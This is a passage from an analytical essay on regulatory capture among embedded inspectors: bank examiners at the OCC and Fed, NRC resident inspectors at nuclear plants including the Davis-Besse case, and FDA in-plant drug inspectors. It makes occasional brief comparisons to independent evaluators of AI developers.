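A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank had left the office's results out of routine reports to the OCC in early 2012, and that the OCC had not promptly asked for them. The office broke its own risk limits more than 300 times in four months. Some of the warning signs were in documents the OCC already had, but its examiners learned from newspapers how big the positions were.

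The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had recommended a full examination of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in 2010. The New York Fed never carried it out, partly because its team at JPMorgan changed and partly because it coordinated poorly with the OCC. Friendship with bankers isn't necessary to explain either failure, although a less trusting examiner might have followed up on the missing reports sooner.

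Thomas Curry, who led the OCC from 2012, asked a panel of former and foreign supervisors to review the agency's oversight of large banks. In December 2013, the panel urged the OCC to reconsider keeping so many examiners inside those banks. The OCC then planned to move resident examiners out. Supporters hoped the move would spare supervisors "a form of Stockholm Syndrome", in the words of American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*.

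Curry's successor, Joseph Otting, who had previously run a bank, cancelled the plan in 2017. The OCC cited Manhattan rents and the time examiners would waste travelling. Otting called the move "not practical", according to PYMNTS's *Otting Reverses Policy And Lets Bank Examiners Stay*. Those are real drawbacks, but they have no bearing on whether resident examiners were too lenient.

### The building or the hierarchy

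Segarra worked in the same bank as her colleagues but came to a harsher view than they did, so working inside Goldman was not enough to make an examiner lenient, at least within seven months. She might have softened after five years, as her more experienced colleagues may have done. But her own superiors overruled and dismissed her, which is what Beim's interviewees had described.

The remark about capture setting in within three weeks also seems like odd evidence against proximity. Three weeks is a short time to make friends, but it is long enough for an examiner to start copying how a new boss talks to bankers, or to be impressed by people who know far more about their business than the examiner does. Moving the team across the street would do little to reduce the boss's influence, though it might weaken the bankers'.

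The worry that Goldman would stop volunteering information resembles the fear of losing access, which remote evaluators also have. Closeness probably makes that fear worse, because a resident examiner has to face the same people the next day.

A chain of approval adds a further term to the simple equation for oversight:

chance a fault becomes known = chance the examiner sees it × chance the examiner reports it × chance the superiors let it through

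The hypothetical resident evaluator from earlier sees 70% of faults and reports 80% of those, so 56% become known if managers pass on every finding. If three layers of management each pass on 90% of findings, the figure falls to 41%. If each passes on only 80%, it falls to 29%, about the same as for the remote evaluator with no managers at all. An agency could therefore lose most of what it gains by moving evaluators closer. This is not a reason to keep them remote, because a remote evaluator with the same managers would lose just as large a share of findings.

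Layers of review also protect against capture, so removing them has a drawback. GAO recommends them because they leave a bank with little to gain from winning over any one examiner. But they can also block the findings of an examiner who hasn't been captured. Recording the examiner's original conclusion and who changed it would partly address this, since a reviewer could later tell whether the change corrected a captured examiner or overruled an independent one.

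The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 revived the argument. The bank had lost heavily on bonds as interest rates rose, and its depositors fled. The Bank Policy Institute points out that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the end of 2022. Six directly concerned managing liquidity, one concerned interest rates, and thirteen concerned information technology and security. Supervisors had spent 25,000 hours on scheduled work there that year and still rated the bank satisfactory overall. The Institute concludes that the bank had too many examiners rather than too few.

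That goes too far, because fewer examiners with the same priorities would presumably have found even less. But the case does show that examiners can produce a long list of findings and still miss the fault that matters. It is also weak evidence that examiners are lenient in general. The Institute notes that the Federal Reserve rated fewer than half of large financial institutions satisfactory in late 2022, and captured supervisors would probably have given better ratings.

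Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, commissioned an outside review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In September 2026 she used its early findings to argue for new reporting practices among supervisors, according to *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026). The review found that examiners were slow to act on risks they had identified, according to 杨's Chinese news report, *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*. Bowman blamed the Federal Reserve's many committees. She thinks they delay decisions and let people deny responsibility when a bank gets into trouble, which is much the same complaint Beim had heard 17 years earlier.

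### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would regroup supervision by its 12 regional banks into five regions, each with a single leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). The OCC had reorganised a year earlier, and now has one group for banks with more than $500 billion in assets or a foreign parent and two for smaller banks (Orrick, 2025, *OCC announces forthcoming changes to its organizational structure*). Neither change appears to determine where examiners sit.

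New instructions to examiners matter more for what a resident can accomplish. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, set out the Federal Reserve's version:

- To issue a matter requiring attention over a threat to a bank's soundness, staff must believe that the problem has caused significant financial harm or creates "a significant probability of significant harm". Lesser problems get a comment that the bank is free to ignore.
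- If the bank finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts fixing it, that too will normally lead only to a comment.
- Examiners should accept the word of a bank's internal auditors that it has fixed a problem, unless the auditing is unsatisfactory or the auditors have not checked.
- Reviews that compare several of the largest banks on one subject now need a senior official's approval.
- Banks are encouraged to report examiners who break these rules to the examiners' superiors.

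Regulators argue that examiners had become preoccupied with paperwork, and Silicon Valley Bank is an example. *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*, a Reuters article in the Miami Herald, quotes critics who reply that poor controls and governance often lead to financial losses later. The London Whale case supports the critics, since broken risk limits and missing reports came before most of the losses.

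Two of the rules affect the benefits and risks of having examiners work inside banks. Relying on internal auditors gives up some of the benefit, because examiners on site could check for themselves whether a bank has fixed a problem. Inviting banks to complain gives examiners a new reason to avoid conflict, but it may also restrain unreasonable examiners, whom banks say they are afraid to challenge. The Bank Policy Institute reports a saying among supervisors that "examiners have long memories".

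The OCC has also been reviewing its outstanding matters requiring attention against a similar standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* reported that Bowman planned to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision division from 500 people to 350.

By June 2026, the Federal Reserve considered about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The rating system changed during that period, so the banks themselves may not have improved.

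### Missing records and unchecked conflicts

In 2019, GAO examined whether anyone could detect capture at the OCC. Its staff interviewed 69 large-bank supervisors and read the files of three examinations. They found that teams did not have to document the internal deliberations or conversations with a bank that led to important decisions. The OCC also required teams to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager had weakened an examiner's finding after a call from the bank, the file might contain no record of the call or the original wording.

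The OCC had rules against conflicts of interest, but no policy requiring it to check its own data for active conflicts when it chose staff for a bank's team. When it assessed the risk of capture across the agency, it considered only the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners were rotating between banks. Examiners-in-charge had to move to a different bank every five years, but the deputy comptrollers above them, who were each responsible for several banks, did not have to rotate.

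The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations, disagreed with five and took no position on three. GAO's finding of weak safeguards does not show that examiners were captured, and three examinations are too few to represent the whole agency. But missing records also make it harder for the OCC to prove that its examiners were independent.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) covers the FDIC, which had better policies that staff did not always follow. Managers sometimes did not clearly document how they had concluded that a bank had dealt with a recommendation. FDIC rules also required the agency to check for bias in the working papers of any examiner-in-charge who left to join a bank they had examined in the previous 18 months. However, the agency had no process for finding out where departing staff were going, so it could easily miss cases that required a review.

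GAO also describes pressures that a financial check would not reveal. Bankers can make confrontation so unpleasant, and cooperation so socially or intellectually rewarding, that an examiner starts to avoid necessary arguments. Examiners embedded in large banks are particularly exposed to these pressures.

### When examiners go to work for banks

In 1934, after Detroit's two largest banking groups had collapsed, Senator James Couzens proposed barring federal examiners from bank jobs for two years after they left government. The Detroit banks had regularly hired the examiners who inspected them. Alfred Leyburn, an examiner, objected that people in his job had nothing to look forward to unless they could go into a bank. Couzens eventually dropped the idea.

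Congress passed a narrower bar in 2004, after the OCC's former examiner-in-charge at Riggs Bank took a job there. Riggs had helped the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money. Under the law, someone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months in government may not accept pay from that bank or its parent company for a year after leaving. Offenders can be removed from the job, banned from the industry for up to five years, fined up to $250,000, or given a combination of these penalties.

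The post-employment bar covers only examiners with broad, continuing responsibility for one bank. This excludes most of a large team, although the Federal Reserve widened its own definition from 2017. A senior examiner at one Wall Street bank can join a competitor immediately. Examiners can generally join law and consulting firms too, provided they do not work directly for the bank they examined. GAO warns that such firms may offer jobs on behalf of their banking clients.

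With a stricter bar, the agencies would lose recruits, as Leyburn predicted. Whether the bar would be worth that loss depends on whether banks hire examiners to reward leniency or to gain their expertise. Economists call the second view "regulatory schooling", and if it is right, strictness can help an examiner's career. The idea dates back to at least 1930, when the head of the OCC described his examiners as a training school for bankers.

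Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation*, tested the two views using the published CVs of a large number of federal and state regulators. More regulators left for private jobs during economic booms. Moves in both directions also increased when enforcement in a state was intense. They favoured the schooling explanation, because one would expect banks to hire fewer regulators during tough enforcement if they mainly rewarded leniency.

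The evidence is indirect because it compares places and periods rather than individual examiners. During a crackdown, banks may hire examiners for expertise they suddenly need while favoring those who treated them kindly. Schooling can also do harm, because an examiner who expects to sell knowledge of the rules has a reason to prefer complicated ones.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial companies that hired former regulators. The companies' measures of risk fell soon after the hires, which suggests that companies hire former regulators when they want help managing risk. This is reassuring about the regulators' work in their new jobs, but less informative about how they treated the companies while supervising them.

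There is better evidence of favours at the US patent office. GAO cites Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), who found that patent examiners granted weaker patents to clients of law firms in the regions where the examiners later went to work. This suggests that the examiners were trying to please a set of possible employers, not only the firm that eventually hired them. A one-year bar on joining a single named bank would do little to reduce that kind of incentive.

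Former supervisors can also take secrets with them. In 2015, Fortune reported that an employee who had left the New York Fed for Goldman Sachs had passed confidential supervisory information to the bank.

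## Inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants

A typical American nuclear plant has two resident inspectors who work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants. Their reports are public. Since 1978 the NRC has repeatedly changed its rule on how long an inspector may stay at one plant. It wants inspectors who know the plant well but have not grown too close to the people who run it.

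### Leaving the regional office

In the mid-1970s, inspectors travelled to the plants from five regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (1983). They spent much of that time reading records rather than watching people work.

A trial of stationing inspectors near reactors ran from June 1974 to October 1976. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, a paper he wrote as the NRC's top manager, recounts what followed. Staff concluded that the arrangement made better use of inspectors' time. In April 1977 they compared five degrees of closeness:

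- inspectors based in regional offices, as before
- inspectors based in the vicinity of a plant
- inspectors working full time at the plant
- an inspector at the plant 24 hours a day
- an inspector in the control room 24 hours a day

They recommended stationing full-time inspectors at the plant, an arrangement that compared well on competence, usefulness, flexibility, objectivity and the effect on the operator's motivation. Callan reports no measurements to support the finding on objectivity, so the trial is better evidence that resident inspectors save time than that they stay impartial.

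The commissioners approved the plan in June 1977, and the first 20 inspectors took up their posts in 1978. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum, 2014). Lochbaum had taught reactor technology to NRC inspectors and was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the agency.

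Congress worried that one resident inspector might not know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, and that frequent contact with the plant's staff might make the inspector less objective. To address the first concern, the NRC sent specialists from its regional offices to support the residents. To address the second, it chose experienced inspectors, limited them to three years at a site, tightened the code of conduct and kept them in frequent contact with regional supervisors. It also wanted at least two residents at every operating site, but could not afford them at first.

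### The working day and the conduct rules

Resident inspectors visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and walk through the plant to look at equipment. They check whether the operator has fixed the problems it has recorded. Plant workers can bring them safety concerns. When something goes wrong, the residents are the first to evaluate it for the NRC. They do some of their inspections at night or on weekends. The NRC had about 150 residents in December 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

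Federal regulations give resident inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, once they have met the security and radiation rules. The operator must also give them office space and may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Some AI evaluators now have similar access, but an AI developer can withdraw it, unlike a plant operator. Plant operators pay for the inspections, because the NRC has to recover nearly all of its budget through fees. The fees are compulsory, so an operator that dislikes a report cannot pay a different inspector instead.

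The NRC publishes the residents' assessments every quarter (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*), so outsiders can see what inspectors found at a plant. They can't do this for most bank examinations. However, the agency's internal watchdog, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), found that some reports listed the documents inspectors had reviewed more fully than others. The NRC responded with training and plans for a clearer standard.

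Resident inspectors usually live in the communities around their plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any earlier relationships with the plant's staff or contractors. The NRC also forbids certain employees to own shares in listed nuclear companies. Such rules can do little to prevent ordinary contact in a small town, where an inspector and a plant manager may have children at the same school.

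Supervisors are supposed to watch for signs that an inspector is losing objectivity, which the NRC has defined as being free from both partiality and antagonism towards the operator. Under an early set of criteria reproduced in GAO's report, a supervisor should ask whether the inspector independently checks what the operator says and whether he or she becomes defensive on the operator's behalf. Saying "we" about the plant was considered too trivial to count. Kwak would presumably have disagreed, given how much importance he attached to a bank regulator saying "I'm one of you".

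Under some of the other criteria, inspectors showed objectivity if they generally agreed with regional managers about the significance of events and supported the managers' final decisions. By this standard, a resident inspector who rightly thought the regional office too relaxed would have looked biased. The New York Fed had similar trouble telling an examiner with poor judgement from one who merely disagreed with the boss.

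The NRC has procedures for staff who disagree with their managers. In 2025 its inspector general investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings of apparent violations, and did not substantiate it. The supervisor had sometimes come to agree with an inspector. The NRC had issued one of the disputed violations as an "observation", a milder form of criticism, and the plant had not dealt with it when the investigation ended.

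Inspectors posted in pairs can notice changes in each other. The NRC used to assign each site one more resident inspector than the site had reactors. In 2000 it dropped the extra inspector at sites with more than one reactor, so a plant with two reactors went from three residents to two. Sites with one reactor kept their two inspectors. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the agency was blinding itself.

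### From three years to ten

The NRC has usually lengthened its limit on a resident's stay because it was short of inspectors or money.

| Period | Normal limit at one plant | Main reason for the change | Share of a full stay left after learning the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–81 | 3 years | To protect objectivity | 33–67% |
| 1981–84 | 5 years | Trouble recruiting and keeping residents | 60–80% |
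| 1984–88 | None | Advice from GAO | – |
| 1988–98 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant | 60–80% |
| 1998–2025 | 7 years | Budget | 71–86% |
| Since September 2025 | 10 years | Trouble filling posts | 80–90% |

The last column uses the one to two years that most residents told GAO they needed to get to know a plant:

share of the stay left = (length of stay − time spent learning) ÷ length of stay

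Raising the limit from three years to five adds 13 to 27 percentage points to the share of a posting that comes after the initial learning period, but raising it from seven to ten adds only 4 to 9. The expertise argument for longer stays therefore weakens as the limit rises, while there is no obvious reason for the risk of familiarity to stop growing. The calculation assumes that learning is finished after two years, but some resident inspectors told GAO that it took a couple of years before they began to see patterns in isolated faults that pointed to deeper problems.

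In 1983 GAO accepted that moving inspectors around helped objectivity by broadening their experience, but it opposed forcing them to move. Federal allowances did not cover the full cost of a move, and the NRC estimated that the average resident would lose about $7,700. Because it feared resignations, the NRC had not yet made anyone leave under the five-year rule. GAO warned that if the NRC enforced the rule, it might lose some of its most experienced inspectors and have to train replacements.

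GAO's main evidence came from the start of the programme, when the NRC reassigned regional inspectors to plants. In about a year, 17% of its inspectors of operating reactors left, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left were regional inspectors who had been told to move to a plant or expected to be told. This shows that forced moves can lead inspectors to leave, but these inspectors had not signed up for a job at a plant. Someone who accepts a resident's post knowing it will end in five years may be more willing to move when it does.

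There was little evidence that long stays did any harm. The NRC told GAO that objectivity had not been a significant problem, and Canada had kept two inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without moving them or identifying a case of lost objectivity. But neither country seems to have had a good way of detecting such cases, and GAO called the NRC's measures limited. In one case that came to light, an inspector based in a regional office had accepted free tickets to a show from a utility employee. The NRC suspended the inspector for 30 days without pay and barred the inspector from further inspections of the plant.

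GAO suggested cheaper ways to get a fresh view of a plant. The NRC could change a resident's supervisor every three years, have supervisors visit monthly instead of quarterly, and send residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time. Most of the 21 residents GAO interviewed liked the idea of temporary postings. One said that inspectors have to judge whether a plant is clean enough, which is hard for someone who sees only one plant.

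The NRC followed GAO's advice in January 1984 and stopped setting a fixed length for a resident inspector's stay. Four years later it set a desired maximum of five years, citing objectivity as one reason. Callan's paper describes no scandal or study that prompted the reversal.

### Whether the limit drove inspectors away

The NRC had about 170 to 175 resident inspectors during a period when the five-year limit was in force, according to Callan's 1997 paper.

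| Fiscal year | Moved to another NRC job | Left the NRC | Total, as a share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 15 | 4 | 11.0% |
| 1995 | 16 | 8 | 13.5% |
| 1996 | 19 | 8 | 15.5% |
| 1997 | 22 | 17 | 22.3% |

Only one of the 17 who left the agency in 1997 was retiring. Between April 1994 and November 1997, the average time that residents had spent at their current plant also fell, from 1.79 years to 1.36 for ordinary residents and from 2.33 years to 2.13 for senior residents, who lead the inspectors at a site.

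The five-year limit does not explain the inspectors' short stays very well. If inspectors arrived at a steady rate and all stayed for five years, they would on average be 2.5 years into their stay at any given moment. Senior residents were not far below that average, but ordinary residents were barely halfway to it, so many must have left long before reaching the limit. More than half of all departures were to other jobs in the NRC, and some ordinary residents had been promoted to senior posts at other plants.

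The limit had also stayed the same while departures doubled. In late 1994, the agency had begun to consider relocation bonuses of 10% to 25% of salary for residents. Callan left the causes of the rise in departures to a later review. A limit could still discourage people from taking the job or lead them to look for their next post early, and neither effect would show up as inspectors leaving in their fifth year.

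The NRC raised the limit from five years to seven mostly to save money. Suspending the five-year rule for two years was projected to save $1.75 million, and the agency began to phase in longer stays case by case in fiscal year 1998. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) records that in August 1998 the commissioners set a seven-year limit for new residents because of "the realities of the budget situation". They left open a return to five years if future budgets allowed it. Since the new limit applied to every plant, no plants remained under the old one for comparison.

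By 2025 the agency was again struggling to fill posts. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) blamed the requirement that inspectors move at least every seven years, and voted to extend the limit to ten. The commissioners approved the change that September (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). They also opened the posts to applicants with physical science backgrounds, as well as engineers.

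Recruitment now looks like a bigger problem than retention. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Recruiting and Retention Activities* (2024) found, partly from surveys of residents, that the agency was effective at keeping staff with critical skills, but it also found that recruiting could improve. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% of full staffing in 2025, an improvement on previous years. It does not give a departure rate to compare with the 1997 rate of 22%.

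The ten-year limit has exceptions. In 2024 the NRC began to allow an inspector to serve more than one tour at the same plant, even without a break, depending on factors such as whether other candidates are available and whether the plant's senior managers have changed. A change of managers would end some of the inspector's old relationships, but not those with the rest of the staff.

One inspector served as a resident at a plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer, and then became a resident at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. Someone complained that this broke the rules on objectivity. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that managers had been allowed to approve the posting, but that the agency's guidance was contradictory, because one manual set a firm limit of seven years and another allowed exceptions. The NRC removed the firm limit.

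NRC staff told the commissioners that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity from longer stays. One measure the agency tracks, residents' objectivity through diverse experience, got a red rating in 2025, the worst available. Aird attributes this to the government shutdown late in the year and expects the rating to recover. Even a green rating would show only that residents had the intended experience, not that their reports were impartial. Experiments in other fields test the effects of rotation more directly.

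### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant.

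There had been visible signs. Rust particles kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors in the reactor building, and boric acid built up on the air coolers. During a shutdown in spring 2000, plant staff wrote a report about rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The NRC's inspector general later found that the report had reached an inspector at the site, but the agency did not pursue it.

An internal NRC task force concluded in 2002 that the agency, the operator and the industry had all failed to learn from leaks at other plants, and that the NRC had not put together the information it already had. It also found gaps in staffing and in inspectors' training. GAO reported in 2004 that inspections had given the NRC an incomplete picture, and that the agency had regarded the operator as a good performer. Neither inquiry treated friendship between the resident inspectors and the plant's staff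 as the main cause.

The clearest case of deference involved staff at NRC headquarters rather than inspectors stationed at a plant. In 2001 the NRC asked plants whose nozzles were at risk of cracking to inspect them by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, but let the plant run until February 2002. The inspector general found that a wish to reduce the cost to the operator drove much of that decision.

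In a similar case in 2019, industry visitors met senior NRC managers in private and asked them to halt a series of experiments on electrical explosions. A manager stopped the tests the same day. The visitors had objected to the test procedures, but the NRC later ran the experiments with essentially the same procedures. The inspector general found that undocumented contacts had influenced the decision and cost the agency about $377,000. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing this, because the managers had not announced the meeting or properly recorded it.

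The residents at Davis-Besse were close enough to see the evidence but did not realise what it meant. A shared outlook may have contributed, since the residents and the plant's staff both treated the deposits as a routine nuisance. But people elsewhere in the NRC and the industry also underestimated the danger of boric acid, so the residents may not have picked up that view from the plant. An inspector who had recently worked at another plant, or a corrosion specialist on a short visit, might have asked why the filters clogged so often.

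Resident inspectors have sometimes struggled to get expert help. In a 2014 survey that Lochbaum reports, only 52% said they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions. He recalls teaching a man who had 30 years' experience with one type of reactor but whom the NRC was training on another.

Some faults are hidden even from an inspector who looks in the right place. In April 2020, resident inspectors at the Diablo Canyon plant in California documented a complete walkdown of a backup system that supplies cooling water. That July the operator found a leak through the wall of a pipe, according to the NRC, which has cited the case as an example of corrosion under insulation.

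### What residents add to the findings

No study appears to measure how many more faults the NRC finds or reports by stationing inspectors at plants. The agency put resident inspectors at every operating site within a few years, leaving no plants without them for comparison. Its inspection manual calls on-site inspection the most effective method (NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025)), but this is a policy statement that also covers visiting inspectors.

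A review of serious findings gives indirect and rather unflattering evidence about resident inspectors' work. The NRC grades findings by colour, and green is the least serious. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) reports how 84 findings worse than green came to light between 2015 and 2024. About 35% came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation protection. The other 65% either became obvious when something went wrong or came from investigations of particular events, follow-up of operators' own reports, or an annual exercise in which residents examine how the plant handles selected problems. Apart from that exercise, residents' routine equipment checks do not appear on the list.

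The routine checks may still be useful. A resident who gets a faulty pump repaired early may prevent a serious finding, and nobody counts the accidents avoided this way. Residents also help investigate events. But since the programme is justified by daily observation, the people who run it should be able to say how many serious faults that observation has caught.

The pandemic came closer to a natural experiment. Green findings that NRC inspectors identified themselves fell to a low in 2020 and then rose as inspections recovered, while findings revealed by a failure changed much less. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, attributes the low to disrupted inspections. This is consistent with inspectors finding more problems when they are at the plant. But inspector-identified findings had been falling since 2015, partly because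 the NRC changed how inspectors decided whether a problem was worth recording, and the figures do not separate resident from visiting inspectors.

The NRC's regions differed widely in how many green findings they recorded, and the gap peaked in 2013. All the regions had resident inspectors, so residence cannot explain the difference. The agency responded with guidance and training on what to record, and the regions' counts became more similar. The number of findings therefore depends partly on what managers tell inspectors to write down.

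The NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) describes an anonymous form that residents can fill in when they leave the programme. One of the reasons for leaving they can tick is "Management Promotes Industry Over Adequate Safety". If the agency published the totals each year, they would show whether departing residents think the pressure to be lenient comes from their managers.

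### After the cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. That July the agency told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks under each procedure instead of an average number. The commissioners approved deeper cuts in March 2026. Together with proposed changes to security inspections, these cuts would reduce routine inspection by 38%, from about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site to about 1,250.

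Every operating plant keeps at least two residents. King's paper made this a starting assumption, citing the value of daily observation and quick responses to events. The cuts fall more heavily on inspectors who visit from regional offices. A large engineering inspection will happen every three years instead of annually, and residents will take over some of the specialists' work. The commissioners ordered training for this (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Residents with time to spare may also inspect other plants, which would give them some of the outside experience that GAO recommended in 1983.

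The new arrangement relies more on the inspectors closest to the plant and less on specialists who see many plants, even though specialist knowledge was missing at Davis-Besse. The NRC is also cutting the hours inspectors spend reviewing boric acid corrosion. King cites survey data and the industry's performance as the reasons. The agency will keep the rest of that inspection largely unchanged because a failure there could release radioactive material.

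The residents may also become closer to the plants socially. The ten-year limit on tours took effect as the visits were being cut. The commissioners also made it standard practice to let residents work from home full time for up to three years after a tour ends, so they don't have to move. An inspector could therefore live beside the same plant for 13 years. Letting inspectors stay should make the job easier to fill, and someone who no longer inspects the plant has fewer chances to do it favours. But the inspector's successor may have to criticise the plant in front of a colleague who has many friends there.

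NRC staff justify the cuts by pointing to the industry's improving safety record. The number of events that could have led to an accident fell by about 60% over 25 years, and emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s. King credits better equipment and maintenance, among other things. But plants achieved that record under the fuller inspection programme, so it cannot show how they will perform with less inspection. Inspectors will also write up fewer minor findings under the changes, though operators must still correct the problems. With fewer published findings, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a plant has improved or its inspectors are reporting less.

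The commissioners have asked for an assessment of the combined effects, with a target date of December 2028. They have said that inspections could increase again if safety declines significantly, but someone would have to notice the decline first, and Davis-Besse had looked like a well-run plant until workers found the hole.

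## Drug and food inspectors in the plants they check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medicines, medical devices and most foods, also has "resident" staff, but it uses the word differently from the nuclear regulator. An FDA resident post is a small local office whose inspectors visit plants in the area. Gerald Vince, who worked for the agency from 1960 to 1998, mentions one in Cleveland in a 1998 FDA oral history. Another, in Richmond, Virginia, appears in an FDA interview from 2001. The agency's criminal investigators use the term in the same way, and their organisation chart, *Office of Criminal Investigations*, shows resident posts in cities including Boston, Atlanta and San Juan.

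FDA residents are therefore more like the examiners who drove to small banks than the inspectors at nuclear plants. But the FDA once kept inspectors inside drug factories for months at a time.

### Nearly a year inside a drug factory

In 1962, Congress introduced the principle that drug companies should follow "good manufacturing practices", such as testing raw materials and keeping a record of every batch. Many companies struggled to comply. One FDA official wanted to put all drugs under the certification system that already covered antibiotics. His colleague Alfred Barnard replied that certification did no more than any other system to make drugs safe. Barnard recalled in his FDA oral history that he wanted inspectors to stay in a plant "long enough to really learn how the operation was conducted" and whether the company could repeat its process consistently. The agency followed his suggestion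 and set up the Intensified Drug Inspection Program of the late 1960s and early 1970s.

Vince coordinated the programme in the Detroit district for two and a half to three years. Teams sometimes spent almost a full year at large companies such as Upjohn, Parke-Davis and Eli Lilly, and proportionately less time at medium-sized ones. They were supposed to stay until a plant complied, or until they had established that it couldn't and should close. Some teams included the FDA's own laboratory staff, because factories were bringing in automated instruments that ordinary inspectors did not know how to assess. Vince did not know how to assess them, although he had studied chemistry.

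Looking back, Vince thought the programme was probably right but "a bit overdone". Some companies were ignoring basic controls and needed the attention. At companies that were already acceptable, inspectors spent too long looking for minor faults or for faults that managers had not yet had time to fix.

In *God, Motherhood and the Flag*, Junod (2004) quotes a different worry from Paul Hile, a former FDA associate commissioner. The FDA had previously left companies to work out how to obey the law. Hile said that by intervening so directly, the agency took on responsibility for telling them how to run their business. That could compromise an inspector even without a friendship or job offer, because someone who has helped design a process has a stake in finding that it works. An AI evaluator who advises a developer on its safeguards and later assesses them would be in the same position.

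There is little evidence on the programme's results. GAO's 1973 report *Problems In Obtaining And Enforcing Compliance With Good Manufacturing Practices For Drugs* describes what must be this programme, though not by name. The FDA told GAO that the programme had brought "massive improvements" but had used so many resources that the agency stopped it. GAO gives no measurements to support the claim of improvement.

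GAO read the inspection records of five large companies in the programme. All five had critical deviations, the kind most likely to produce adulterated drugs, on successive inspections, as did 30 (44%) of 68 producers that GAO picked at random. This suggests that the improvements were incomplete, but it does not prove that the programme failed. Inspectors who stay for months find more, large companies have more processes that can go wrong, and GAO does not say how the timing of these inspections related to the intensive ones.

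The drawback is easier to see, since long stays leave inspectors less time for other producers. In fiscal year 1972, the FDA devoted 275 person-years to inspecting about 6,400 drug producers, or roughly 11 working days for each. If a team of five had spent a year at one company, it would have used as much time as 116 average producers received. The law required the FDA to inspect every producer at least once every two years, yet in the three districts GAO studied, about 16% had gone without an inspection between April 1969 and March 1971. GAO blamed poor scheduling, emergencies and a shortage of staff, among other things. Long stays at the biggest companies must have made the shortage worse.

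### What headquarters did with the findings

FDA inspectors found many faults even in ordinary visits. In fiscal year 1971 they made nearly 4,000 follow-up inspections of drug producers that had broken the rules before, and more than half of those producers were still breaking them. Over two years, the agency approved only 51 seizures, five prosecutions and two injunctions for such violations. It took no legal action against one small maker of dental drugs, though inspectors recorded 6 deviations on one visit, 23 on the next and 49 on the third.

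GAO attributed the inaction mainly to a lack of guidance on when to go to court. District offices would recommend seizures and headquarters would turn them down, so findings stalled higher up, as they had at the New York Fed. In one case, inspectors had found 26 deviations, but headquarters wanted a laboratory analysis of the drug or other evidence of widespread defects, though the law required neither. Another case, an injunction, took 16 months, 13 of them at headquarters.

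James Nakada, who worked at FDA headquarters in the 1960s, said in the agency's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1982) that he was in the room when a senior official telephoned the Chicago district and ordered inspectors out of an Abbott Laboratories plant. The inspection had been going on for some time, and Nakada thought the district's staff believed they had finally found something. The official denied giving the order. Nakada suspected that the company had complained of harassment, but he did not know.

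The FDA's deputy commissioner at the time had a brother who was a vice president of Abbott. The deputy commissioner had stayed out of many decisions about an earlier Abbott recall for that reason, and Nakada said he had no specific knowledge of any favour. Still, this was the closest known social tie in the affair, and it involved a senior official in Washington rather than the inspectors inside the plant, who wanted to continue.

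### When the same investigator returns

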